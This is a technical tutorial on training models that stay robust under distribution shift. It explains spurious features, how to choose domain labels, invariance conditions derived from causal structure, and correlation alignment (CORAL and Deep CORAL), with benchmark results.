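# Training for robustness across domains when domain labels are missing or unclear: correlation alignment, invariant risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation

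## Why models fail on data from new sources

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train a model on data from some sources so that it also works on data from other sources. Most learning theory assumes that the training examples and all later examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. In practice, the hospital, camera or country that the data come from changes, and the distribution changes with it. A difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data a model is later used on is called a *distribution shift*. A model can lose most of its accuracy under such a shift while still scoring well on new data from its original sources.

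*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A neural network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. It reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The training objective did not discourage this, since the colour of the ground predicted the animal well in the training photographs.

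Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image tagger a photograph of a cow in a pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. The researchers then measured the effect of new locations using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals set off. A classifier trained on ten locations in the American Southwest got the species wrong in 19% of test images from those locations and in 41% of test images from nine new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the gap.

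Models have grown much larger since 2018, but they still fail on data from new sources. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report results for CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, with a small add-on trained on African camera-trap pictures. It scored 84.77% on African pictures and 16.17% on American ones. Scenery may not explain the whole drop, because the two collections also differ in the species they contain.

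Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different ways, so microscope slides from each medical centre have a recognisable look. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models that turn microscope images into numerical features, using 2,000 image patches from five centres and five types of cancer. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. For every image, they also looked at the 50 others with the most similar features. Neighbours with the same cancer type outnumbered neighbours from the same centre in only one of the ten models. Similarities between images from the same centre also affected diagnoses. When a classifier built on Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest neighbours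 behind the error came from the image's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Kömen and colleagues later analysed 20 pathology models and found none that was fully robust to differences between centres, according to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

### Domains, groups and features

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the pooled data:

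$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Every example counts equally in the average loss, so if 90% of the cows stand on grass, a model that gets those right and the rest wrong already has a fairly low loss on cows.

A *domain* is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, with its own distribution over inputs and labels. It might be the data from one hospital, camera location or year. Papers on invariance call domains "environments", which is why formulas usually index them with $e$. A *domain label* records which domain an example came from.

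A *group* is a subset of the data on which one tracks error separately. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) defines it in the usual way, as one combination of a class and an attribute, such as cows on sand. Unlike a domain, which normally contains examples of every class, a group of this kind contains examples of only one.

Most of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, the *representation* $\Phi(x)$, and a final classifier $w$ turns those numbers into a prediction, so that $f(x) = w(\Phi(x))$. A feature is *invariant* if its relation to the label is the same in every domain of interest. It is *spurious* if it predicts the label in the training data but its relation to the label changes between domains. Suppose, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in green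 pastures and 90% in another's. Green pasture is associated with cows in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which is the evidence that it is spurious.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) defines a spurious factor as a hidden cause of the input that is statistically associated with the label but does not cause it. Its example is a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand and performed differently from clinic to clinic. The lighting in the room affects the photograph but does not cause the disease. But if staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor sight, brightness predicts disease, and how well it does so depends on each clinic's habits.

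### Two goals

For a domain $e$, let $R_e(f)$ be the *risk* of the model, meaning its expected loss on data from that domain. Arjovsky and colleagues want to minimise the risk in the worst domain that the model may meet:

$$R_{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f),$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution". The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training domains and also domains that nobody has observed. Nobody can therefore compute $R_{\text{OOD}}$ from data, and a method can lower it only by way of some assumption about what the unseen domains share with the seen ones. Arjovsky and colleagues admit quite far-fetched domains into the set, provided that the average relation between the label and its direct causes stays fixed and the noise in the label stays within bounds. If that relation could change arbitrarily, prediction would be impossible.

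A narrower goal is low risk in the worst *known* group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the training data are a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and they minimise

$$\max_{g \in \{1,\dots,m\}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Such an objective takes the worst case over a set of possible test distributions, called its *uncertainty set*. Here the set contains every possible mixture of the $m$ groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the loss of the worst group, and it is enough to look at one group at a time. A model with low loss on both cows on grass and cows on sand will have low loss on any mixture of the two, but there is no such guarantee for cows in snow.

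Research problems also differ in what the developer may know about the new domain. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) makes the standard distinction. In *domain adaptation*, training can use data from the target domain, usually inputs without labels, such as unlabelled slides from the hospital that will use the model. In *domain generalisation*, training uses no target data, as when a developer ships one model to hospitals not yet known.

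*Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a learner with a small labelled sample from the target domain needs essentially as much source data as a learner with none. This holds until the target sample is large enough to learn from on its own. The theorem concerns domains that an adversary chooses, so a few labelled target examples may still help a good deal on more ordinary problems.

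### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Much of the research on these goals uses artificial datasets, because their makers know exactly which feature is spurious. Two of these datasets appear repeatedly.

Colored MNIST is the work of Arjovsky and colleagues, who built it from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. The construction has three steps:

1. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
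2. A random flip, with probability 0.25, turns the preliminary label into the final one. The final label therefore agrees with the digit class 75% of the time, in every domain.
3. The image gets a colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), except for a random flip whose probability depends on the domain. It is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

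| How often the label agrees with | Training domain A | Training domain B | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| the digit class | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Colour is the better predictor of the label in both training domains, but it is usually wrong in the test domain. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test domain, where random guessing would get 50%. A model given only grey versions of the images got 73.0% on the test domain, close to the 75% ceiling that the random label flips impose on any model that ignores colour.

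Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land as the smallest of the four groups. The validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there are enough of the rare combinations to measure. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts in full:

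| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Some papers swap the group names. Idrissi and colleagues list the 56 images as landbirds on water and the 3,498 as waterbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the swap. The counts are the same, but anyone who takes the names from those tables will misidentify the group on which models do worst.

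On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy from ERM but 60.0% *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so the rare groups barely affect it, and worst-group accuracy is therefore the figure to check. It depends on how the training settings are chosen. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM by choosing the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

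Using a larger pretrained model may not solve the problem seen on Waterbirds, which is a small dataset. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models without any extra training for the task. In one test, UrbanCars, models classify cars as urban or country types despite two misleading cues, the background and an added object such as a cow or a traffic light. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. In matched comparisons that varied only the size of the image encoder, larger models lost 4.2 points of worst-group accuracy on average, but accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the results are too mixed to conclude that size does harm. Worst-group accuracy correlated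 more strongly with the amount of training data, at 0.41.

Supplying information that the training set lacks can improve results on Waterbirds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy even though their training set had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. They used synthetic images to separate the part of a representation that describes the object from the part that describes the background.

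### What the objectives do, and what they need

Three training objectives are designed to get this information from the training data. Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises differences between the feature covariances of two domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest average loss among predefined groups. These aims differ, and Wang and Veitch point out that the notions of invariance in use often contradict one another.

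All three objectives require data that is already divided into domains or groups, but most datasets come without such a division. Researchers routinely shuffle data from different sources together. For example, the handwriting samples behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar blends of writers. This makes the two sets more alike, but Arjovsky and colleagues argue that it also destroys the record of how the data changed from one source to the next.

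Colored MNIST shows what is lost when domain labels are discarded. If its two training domains are pooled in equal parts, colour agrees with the class label 85% of the time and the digit agrees 75% of the time, so colour is the better feature by that measure. The domain labels are needed to see that colour's agreement is 80% in one domain and 90% in the other, while the digit's is 75% in both.

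## Deciding what counts as a domain and what should stay the same

The domains in Colored MNIST are known because they were built into the dataset. With most other data, a developer has to decide which records will serve as domain labels and which property of the features should stay the same across domains. Both decisions come before the choice of objective, because CORAL, IRM and group DRO will run on any division of the data, even if that division is useless.

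### Forms of domain information

The simplest form is a record of where each example came from. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which every example carries a domain label. In five of them, the number and size of the domains vary enormously:

| Task | A domain is | Number of domains | Examples per domain (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in tissue slides | a hospital | 5 | 91,000 |
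| Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | an experimental batch | 51 | 2,500 |
| Name the animal in a camera-trap picture | a camera | 323 | 630 |
| Complete a line of code | a code repository | 8,421 | 18 |
| Predict how a molecule behaves in laboratory tests | a cluster of molecules with a similar structure | 120,084 | 4 |

Even when the source of each example is recorded, developers still have to choose how to group examples into domains. In another of the datasets, of wheat photographs, a domain is one photography session with its own place, time and sensor, but a developer could just as well group the pictures by country or by sensor. The WILDS software package lets users choose which recorded fields define the domains. This choice also affects how much each example counts, because when the package loads data for group-based methods, it picks groups with equal probability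 by default. An example from a small group therefore comes up more often than one from a large group.

Waterbirds records the background of each image, which combines with the class to give four groups. This is more specific than recording the name of a hospital, but in a real project somebody has to suspect the right attribute and then annotate it on every example. A hospital's name can be recorded without suspecting any particular attribute, though it does not show which features differ between hospitals.

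Some domain information is continuous. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cloud-computing company that needs to predict processor load at different times of the day and year. Each data point has its own time, and there are no natural boundaries between domains.

Domains can also overlap. A WILDS dataset of online comments records which of eight demographic identities each comment mentions, so a comment about Black and LGBTQ people belongs to two domains at once. Giving every combination of identities its own domain would remove the overlap but create up to 256 domains, many of them probably tiny.

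*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) treats the true domain as unobserved and the recorded metadata as partial information about it. For example, if a hospital replaced its scanner halfway through the year, the hospital's name would cover two sets of conditions, and training with hospital names as domain labels could not compare the data from before and after the change.

Many datasets have no such record. Some methods guess the domains from a model's mistakes, but they need further assumptions because pooled data alone are not, in general, enough to identify which features are invariant.

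### Three properties that can stay the same

Papers on invariance use the word for at least three different properties of a representation $\Phi$. For any two domains $e$ and $e'$, one can ask for:

- *equal feature distributions*, $P_e(\Phi) = P_{e'}(\Phi)$, so that nobody could tell from the features alone which domain an example came from. CORAL pursues a limited version of this by matching covariances.
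- *equal feature distributions within each class*, $P_e(\Phi \mid Y) = P_{e'}(\Phi \mid Y)$. Cows must look the same to the model in every country, and so must camels, but one country may have more camels.
- *equal label distributions given the features*, $P_e(Y \mid \Phi) = P_{e'}(Y \mid \Phi)$, so that the same feature values imply the same chance of each label everywhere. IRM asks for slightly less, namely that the same classifier is optimal in every domain.

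Group DRO asks for none of these, since it only compares losses.

The three properties conflict when a label is more common in some domains than in others. For example, a medical test might be positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones in every hospital, so $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ is the same everywhere. In a hospital where half the patients are ill, 50% of tests are positive, and a patient who tests positive has a 75% chance of being ill. In a hospital where 90% of patients are ill, 70% of tests are positive, and a patient who tests positive has a 96% chance of being ill. Both $P(\Phi)$ and $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ differ between the two hospitals, even though the test works the same way in each.

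This follows from Bayes' rule. If label frequencies are the same in every domain, then equal $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ implies the other two properties. If they vary and there are two classes, an informative feature can have at most one of the three properties, unless it determines the label with certainty, in which case it can keep both $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ and $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ constant.

Enforcing the wrong property can therefore make a good classifier much less accurate. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two domains that differ only in the frequency of the positive class, which is 50% in one and 90% in the other. If $P(\Phi)$ has to match across the domains, the classifier must predict "positive" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first domain would predict "positive" for half the examples in the second, so it could classify at most 60% of that domain's examples correctly. (The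 paper gives a limit of 20%, which appears to be a slip.) A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the first domain would have lost no accuracy in the second.

Matching $P(\Phi)$ can also be too weak a condition. In Colored MNIST, if the two classes are equally common, about half the images are red in every domain, including the test domain, so colour alone satisfies the condition.

### Choosing the property from a causal diagram

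In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a model *counterfactually invariant* if its prediction would have been the same had the spurious factor been different. This is what a developer ultimately wants, but it can't be observed directly, because nobody can photograph the same patient at the same moment in a different light. They therefore work out which statistical pattern such a model would produce in ordinary data, and show that the pattern depends on the causal relationships between the variables.

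Wang and Veitch extend the analysis to the case where only the domain is recorded. Their diagrams reduce to three chains if we leave out some optional arrows. Arrows run from cause to effect. $Y$ is the label, and $Z$ is the spurious factor, such as lighting. $S$ is the part of the input that $Z$ affects, and $C$ is the part it does not affect. $U$ is a hidden common cause whose distribution changes across domains.

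| Situation | Diagram | The same in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | C ← Y ← U → Z → S | $P(C \mid Y)$ |
| The hidden cause affects the label directly | C → Y ← U → Z → S | $P(C)$ |
| The hidden cause affects the label only through C | Y ← C ← U → Z → S | $P(Y \mid C)$ |

Screening for diabetic eye disease fits the top row. The disease damages blood vessels, and the damage looks the same in photographs from every clinic, however common the disease is there, so the property to enforce is equal $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ across clinics. A classifier trained on such features may still do worse at a new clinic, but only to the extent that the frequency of the disease differs.

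Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful fits the middle row. Cheerful people may write more cheerful reviews and click "helpful" more readily, and they may be more common among book buyers than electronics buyers. The quality of the writing has the same distribution for both products, so equal $P(\Phi)$ is the right condition. That condition does not guarantee good predictions, because the readers' mood still affects the label directly, and the best classifier for books may not be the best for electronics.

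The bottom row covers predicting a disease from its causes. Hospitals serve different populations, so the causes are more common in some hospitals than in others, but they carry the same risk in all of them. Here $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ should stay constant, so IRM's objective is the right one.

How examples entered the dataset can also matter. Veitch and colleagues analyse data that record the spurious factor, as Waterbirds does. If the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the factor, the model's output should be independent of the factor. If the link comes from selection instead, the output should be independent of the factor within each class, provided that the link is purely spurious. For instance, if a dataset included only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films got that many, selection would create a link between genre and quality even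 if there was none before. The two independence conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may leave the dependence in place or discard useful information.

Wang and Veitch showed the effect of a mismatch on two small datasets modelled on Colored MNIST. Each example had a "digit" that agreed with the label 75% of the time and a "colour" that agreed 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the training domain. In one dataset the label generated the digit, and the frequency of each class ranged from 10% to 90% across the training domains. In the other the digit generated the label, and class frequency ranged from 30% to 70%. They compared IRM with a variant that reweights the examples so the classes are equally common in every domain.

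When the label came first, IRM's predictions still depended on colour, while the reweighted variant's did not, and it reached the optimal test accuracy of 75%. When the digit came first, IRM's predictions did not depend on colour, but the reweighted variant gave every input a score of zero. Developers routinely balance the classes when they use IRM, often without documenting it. The experiment suggests that balancing the classes is an assumption about what causes the label.

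It can be hard to tell whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Arjovsky and colleagues present both views of digit recognition in a dialogue at the end of their paper. The writer had a digit in mind, which caused the pixels, but if annotators chose the labels by looking at the pixels, then the pixels caused the labels. An X-ray labelled with a biopsy result is a clearer case, since nobody derived the result from the image. It is therefore worth finding out how the labels were produced before drawing a causal diagram.

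Even when the diagram is correct, the independence condition it implies is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that satisfying the condition puts no limit on how far a model is from counterfactual invariance. For example, a model can satisfy it and still change its predictions when the lighting changes.

In some problems, the rule for predicting the label from the features that cause it changes with the domain. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) studies this case and assumes that domains with a similar style have similar rules. Adapting the rule to each new domain would then make more sense than searching for a single rule that holds everywhere.

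### What makes a division useful

The domains have to differ in the spurious feature. If a developer shuffles a large dataset and cuts it in half, both halves have the same distribution apart from sampling noise, so every feature looks invariant. Genuine domains can have the same problem. *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) discusses features that are invariant across all the training domains but change in a new one. If cows stand on grass equally often in every country in the training set, comparing the countries won't reveal that grass is a spurious feature.

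The division must also preserve the invariant relation, which splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a rule for splitting pooled data safely, which is to use a variable that the label does not influence, such as one that precedes it in time. The relation between the label and its direct causes is then the same in every part. A developer may therefore split patients by date of birth, but splitting them by length of stay in hospital is risky because the illness affects how long they stay. The rule does not ensure that the parts will differ usefully.

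Colored MNIST shows how much depends on the split. Suppose a developer pools 5,000 images from each training domain and loses the domain labels, which leaves colour agreement at 85% and digit agreement at 75%. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the digit and the colour are independent once the label is known. The expected counts are therefore:

| | Colour agrees with label | Colour disagrees | Total |
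|---|---|---|---|
| Digit agrees with label | 6,375 | 1,125 | 7,500 |
| Digit disagrees | 2,125 | 375 | 2,500 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

If we split the images by whether the colour agrees with the label, the digit agrees with the label in 75% of images in both parts (6,375 of 8,500 and 1,125 of 1,500). The colour agrees in 100% of images in one part and 0% in the other. The digit therefore correctly appears invariant and the colour spurious.

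Splitting the images by whether the digit agrees with the label, so that each of the two rows becomes a domain, reverses the conclusion. The colour agrees with the label in 6,375 of the 7,500 images where the digit does and in 2,125 of the 2,500 where it doesn't. That is 85% in both domains, while digit agreement goes from 100% to 0%. An objective that favours a constant $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ would now select the colour, but a classifier that relies on colour alone is right only 10% of the time in the test domain.

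Both splits use a variable computed from the label, so the rule from Peters and colleagues covers neither. The first split happens to work, but a developer could know this only if they already knew that colour is the spurious feature.

### How finely to divide

Merging domains can hide the differences that make them useful. For example, a spurious feature might agree with the label 80%, 90%, 80% and 90% of the time in four hospitals of equal size. If a developer merges the first two and the last two, agreement is 85% in both merged domains and the feature looks invariant. According to Peters and colleagues, pooling gives more statistical power because each domain is larger, but fewer candidate explanations can be ruled out because there are fewer distinct settings.

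Splitting the data too finely causes the opposite problem. With $n$ examples in $m$ equal domains, each domain has $n/m$ examples, and the variance of its estimated average loss is $\sigma^2 m/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss on a single example. Doubling the number of domains doubles this variance without increasing the real differences between domains. Lin and colleagues analyse REx, a relative of IRM that penalises the variance of the loss across domains. They prove that, in a simplified model with about as many domains as examples, REx can select the spurious feature with a probability of at least one quarter, however large the dataset.

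They also tested this on Colored MNIST by dividing its two training domains into 4, 8, 16 and eventually 1,024 domains, while keeping the total at 50,000 images. Test accuracy fell as the number of domains rose. With 1,024 domains of about 49 images each, REx scored 51.7% and IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, scored 50.4%, both close to random guessing.

Splitting a continuous index such as time into bins means choosing between these two problems, because narrow bins contain few examples and wide bins average over the changes inside them. If a spurious link rises steadily from 80% in January to 90% in December, two half-year bins average 82.5% and 87.5%, which reduces the difference from 10 points to 5. If the link depends on the time of day, bins that each cover a whole day may show no difference at all. Choosing good boundaries requires some idea of how the spurious feature varies, and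 Lin and colleagues point out that developers may not have one. Ordinary bins also discard the order of the index, so January is treated as no closer to February than to December.

Lin and colleagues avoid bins by testing whether the label helps predict the time. If $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ does not change over time, the label should not improve a prediction of an example's time once its features are known. Their method trains one model to predict the time from the features and another to predict it from the features and the label, and it penalises the representation when the second model predicts better. A prediction that is wrong by a day adds less to the loss than one that is wrong by a year, so the method uses the order of the index. It pools the examples of each class across all times, so it does not need many examples at any one time. The method scored 67.2% on the version of Colored MNIST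 with 1,024 domains.

The comparison can miss a link that is strong in midsummer and equally weak at both ends of the year, because squared error depends on the average time.

### Questions to answer before choosing an objective

1. Will the model meet new domains or a changed mix of known ones? New domains call for a property that should extend beyond the training data, while a changed mix calls for low error on the worst known group. Some tasks involve both. One WILDS dataset trains on satellite images from before 2013, tests on images from 2016 onwards, and scores the model on its worst region.

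2. Could the label have influenced the variable that defines the domains? If so, the split may create or destroy an apparent invariance.

3. How did the labels come about, and does their frequency differ between domains? The answer determines which of the three properties is appropriate, and whether balancing the classes will help or do harm.

4. Does every domain contain enough examples of every class? Groups that combine a class with an attribute contain only one class each, so they suit group DRO but not IRM. The best classifier for a group of waterbirds always answers "waterbird", whatever the picture shows. For IRM, the background alone would have to define the domains.

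5. Are the training domains typical of the ones the model will meet? *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many domains a learner needs in order to do reasonably well on every domain in a family, and it assumes that the learner's domains are a random sample from that family. Hospitals that volunteer their data may not be.

6. Will the domain, or some metadata about it, be available when the model makes a prediction? If it will, the model can adapt to each domain and may not need a single rule for all of them.

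## Correlation alignment: matching feature statistics

Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares domains through the *covariance matrices* of their features. For $d$ features, a covariance matrix is a $d \times d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and every other entry measures how strongly two features rise and fall together. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) gives the example of Western films. Most people in them wear hats, so a feature that responds to heads may be correlated with one that responds to hats. The correlation may be weaker in other films.

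### Whitening and recolouring

CORAL began as a method for domain adaptation from a labelled source domain to an unlabelled target domain. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, start from features that a fixed model has already computed, and scale each one to mean 0 and variance 1. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrices $C_S$ (source) and $C_T$ (target), and add 1 to each diagonal entry so that both matrices have an inverse.
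2. *Whiten* the source features by multiplying them by $C_S^{-1/2}$, which removes the correlations between them.
3. *Recolour* the result by multiplying it by $C_T^{1/2}$, which puts in the correlations of the target domain.
4. Train a classifier on the new source features with their original labels, and apply it to the target features as they are.

If $C_S$ already has an inverse, we can leave out the added 1s, and the new source covariance is then exactly the target's:

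$$C_T^{1/2} C_S^{-1/2} \, C_S \, C_S^{-1/2} C_T^{1/2} = C_T.$$

For a single feature with variance 4 in the source and 9 in the target, whitening divides the source feature by 2 and recolouring multiplies it by 3. Scaling the feature to variance 1 in both domains would also work, but scaling features one at a time leaves the correlations between them unchanged.

According to Sun and colleagues, whitening both domains without recolouring fails because the two domains probably vary along different directions in the feature space. In their experiments, recolouring the source to match the target worked better than the reverse. Their method took less than a minute on a laptop for 795 source and 2,817 target images with 4,096 features each. Its main limitation is that it applies a linear correction to features that are fixed in advance.

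### Deep CORAL

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the comparison into a loss, so that a network can learn features whose covariances already match:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2.$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Dividing by $d^2$ turns the sum into an average over entries, and the 4 cancels when one computes the gradient. The full training loss is

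$$\ell = \ell_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{CORAL}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled source examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each training step, the same network processes a batch from each domain, and the two batches supply the covariances.

The classification loss is essential because a network can reduce the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point. The features then have zero covariance in both domains, but no classifier can use them. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, point out that constant features also minimise every other measure of distance between domains.

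The features can also shrink without collapsing completely. Halving them all divides the covariances by 4 and the CORAL loss by 16 without aligning the domains any better. If a later layer doubles its weights to compensate, the predictions stay the same. Sun and Saenko applied the penalty to the network's final outputs, where no later layer can undo the shrinking. Smaller outputs therefore make the predictions less confident and can raise the classification loss.

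Deep CORAL chose $\lambda$ so that the classification loss and the CORAL loss were roughly equal at the end of training. The CORAL loss was very small at the start because the last layer began with small random weights, so a low value early in training is not a sign of success. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100 times what it was with the penalty.

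Batch covariances are noisy, so the loss stays above zero even when both batches come from the same domain. For one normally distributed feature with variance 1, the expected loss between two batches of $n$ examples is $1/(n-1)$. This is about 0.008 for batches of 128, the size Sun and Saenko used, and 0.067 for batches of 16. The problem grows with the number of features. Sun and Saenko used only 31 features, one per class. A batch of 32 examples can't give a reliable covariance matrix for 2,048 features.

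### Several training domains and no target data

In domain generalisation there is no target batch, so the penalty compares the training domains with each other. With $M$ domains, one can average it over all pairs:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{e<e'}\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_e - C_{e'}\rVert_F^2.$$

Every domain now has class labels, so all of them contribute to the classification loss. Five hospitals form 10 pairs of domains, but the 323 cameras in the WILDS camera-trap dataset form 52,003, so in practice each training step has to sample a few domains and compare only those.

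The penalty can act only on features that already vary between the training domains. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), CORAL averaged 67.0% over five datasets without target data, slightly below ordinary training at 68.1%.

### The Office experiment

Sun and Saenko tested Deep CORAL on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object in three domains: product pictures from Amazon, photographs from a digital SLR camera and webcam images. Pairing each domain as the source with each of the others as the target gives six shifts. They used AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet.

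| Shift | No adaptation | Deep CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon to SLR | 63.8% | 66.8% |
| Amazon to webcam | 61.6% | 66.4% |
| SLR to Amazon | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| SLR to webcam | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Webcam to Amazon | 49.8% | 51.5% |
| Webcam to SLR | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Average | 70.1% | 72.1% |

Most of the gain came from the two shifts that start from Amazon. The SLR and webcam images are so similar that there was little to correct between them. The linear version averaged 70.4%.

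In *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition*, Muthireddy and Preciado-Grijalva (2021) reran the experiment and found that Deep CORAL raised accuracy on three shifts and lowered it on the other three. On webcam to SLR, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 74.4%. Their network without adaptation was also much less accurate than the original one on most shifts, so the result may reflect their training set-up more than the method.

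The 2016 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* that a ResNet-50 network scores 79.5% on the same six shifts without adaptation, and 90.4% with their best adversarial method. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-50 therefore improved accuracy more than adding Deep CORAL to AlexNet did. On SLR to Amazon, where Deep CORAL reached 52.8%, *PAS* (2026) reports an average of 81.3% for DeiT-Base, a transformer network, after adaptation.

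Pretraining on more data has changed the comparison further. On Office-Home, a larger dataset with 65 kinds of object in four visual styles, Zhang and colleagues list 46.1% accuracy for ResNet-50 without adaptation and 72.6% for the best adapted version. CLIP scores 82.4% without adaptation, according to the survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025). The CORAL loss is still used for specialised data. For example, *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) includes it unchanged.

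### Differences that covariances miss

CORAL assumes that the harmful difference between domains shows up in the covariances, that the classes are about equally common in every domain, and that the domain labels are correct.

Colored MNIST violates the assumption about covariances. Suppose a network has two features, the digit class and the colour, each coded as +1 or −1 for the label it indicates. If the classes are equally common, both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in every domain. Their covariance is $0.5\,(2p-1)$, where $p$ is how often the colour agrees with the label. The covariance is 0.3 in the training domain with 80% agreement and 0.4 in the one with 90%, so the CORAL loss is $2 \times 0.1^2/16 = 0.00125$.

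The penalty therefore reflects a real difference, but the network can remove that difference by dropping either feature. Keeping the colour gives a lower classification loss because colour predicts the label better in training. In *Moment Alignment*, CORAL and ordinary training both averaged 51.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST.

Covariances also don't reflect differences in means. A feature that is always 0 in one hospital and always 10 in another has variance 0 in both, so it adds nothing to the CORAL loss, although it identifies the hospital perfectly. The linear version avoids this by normalising all features to mean 0 first. *CPDA* (2026) describes MMDA, which adds a penalty on the difference in means. *CPDA* also notes that CORAL compares features at a single time step, so in time series it can miss a change in how each value depends on earlier ones, even a switch from positive to negative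 correlation that is obvious on a graph.

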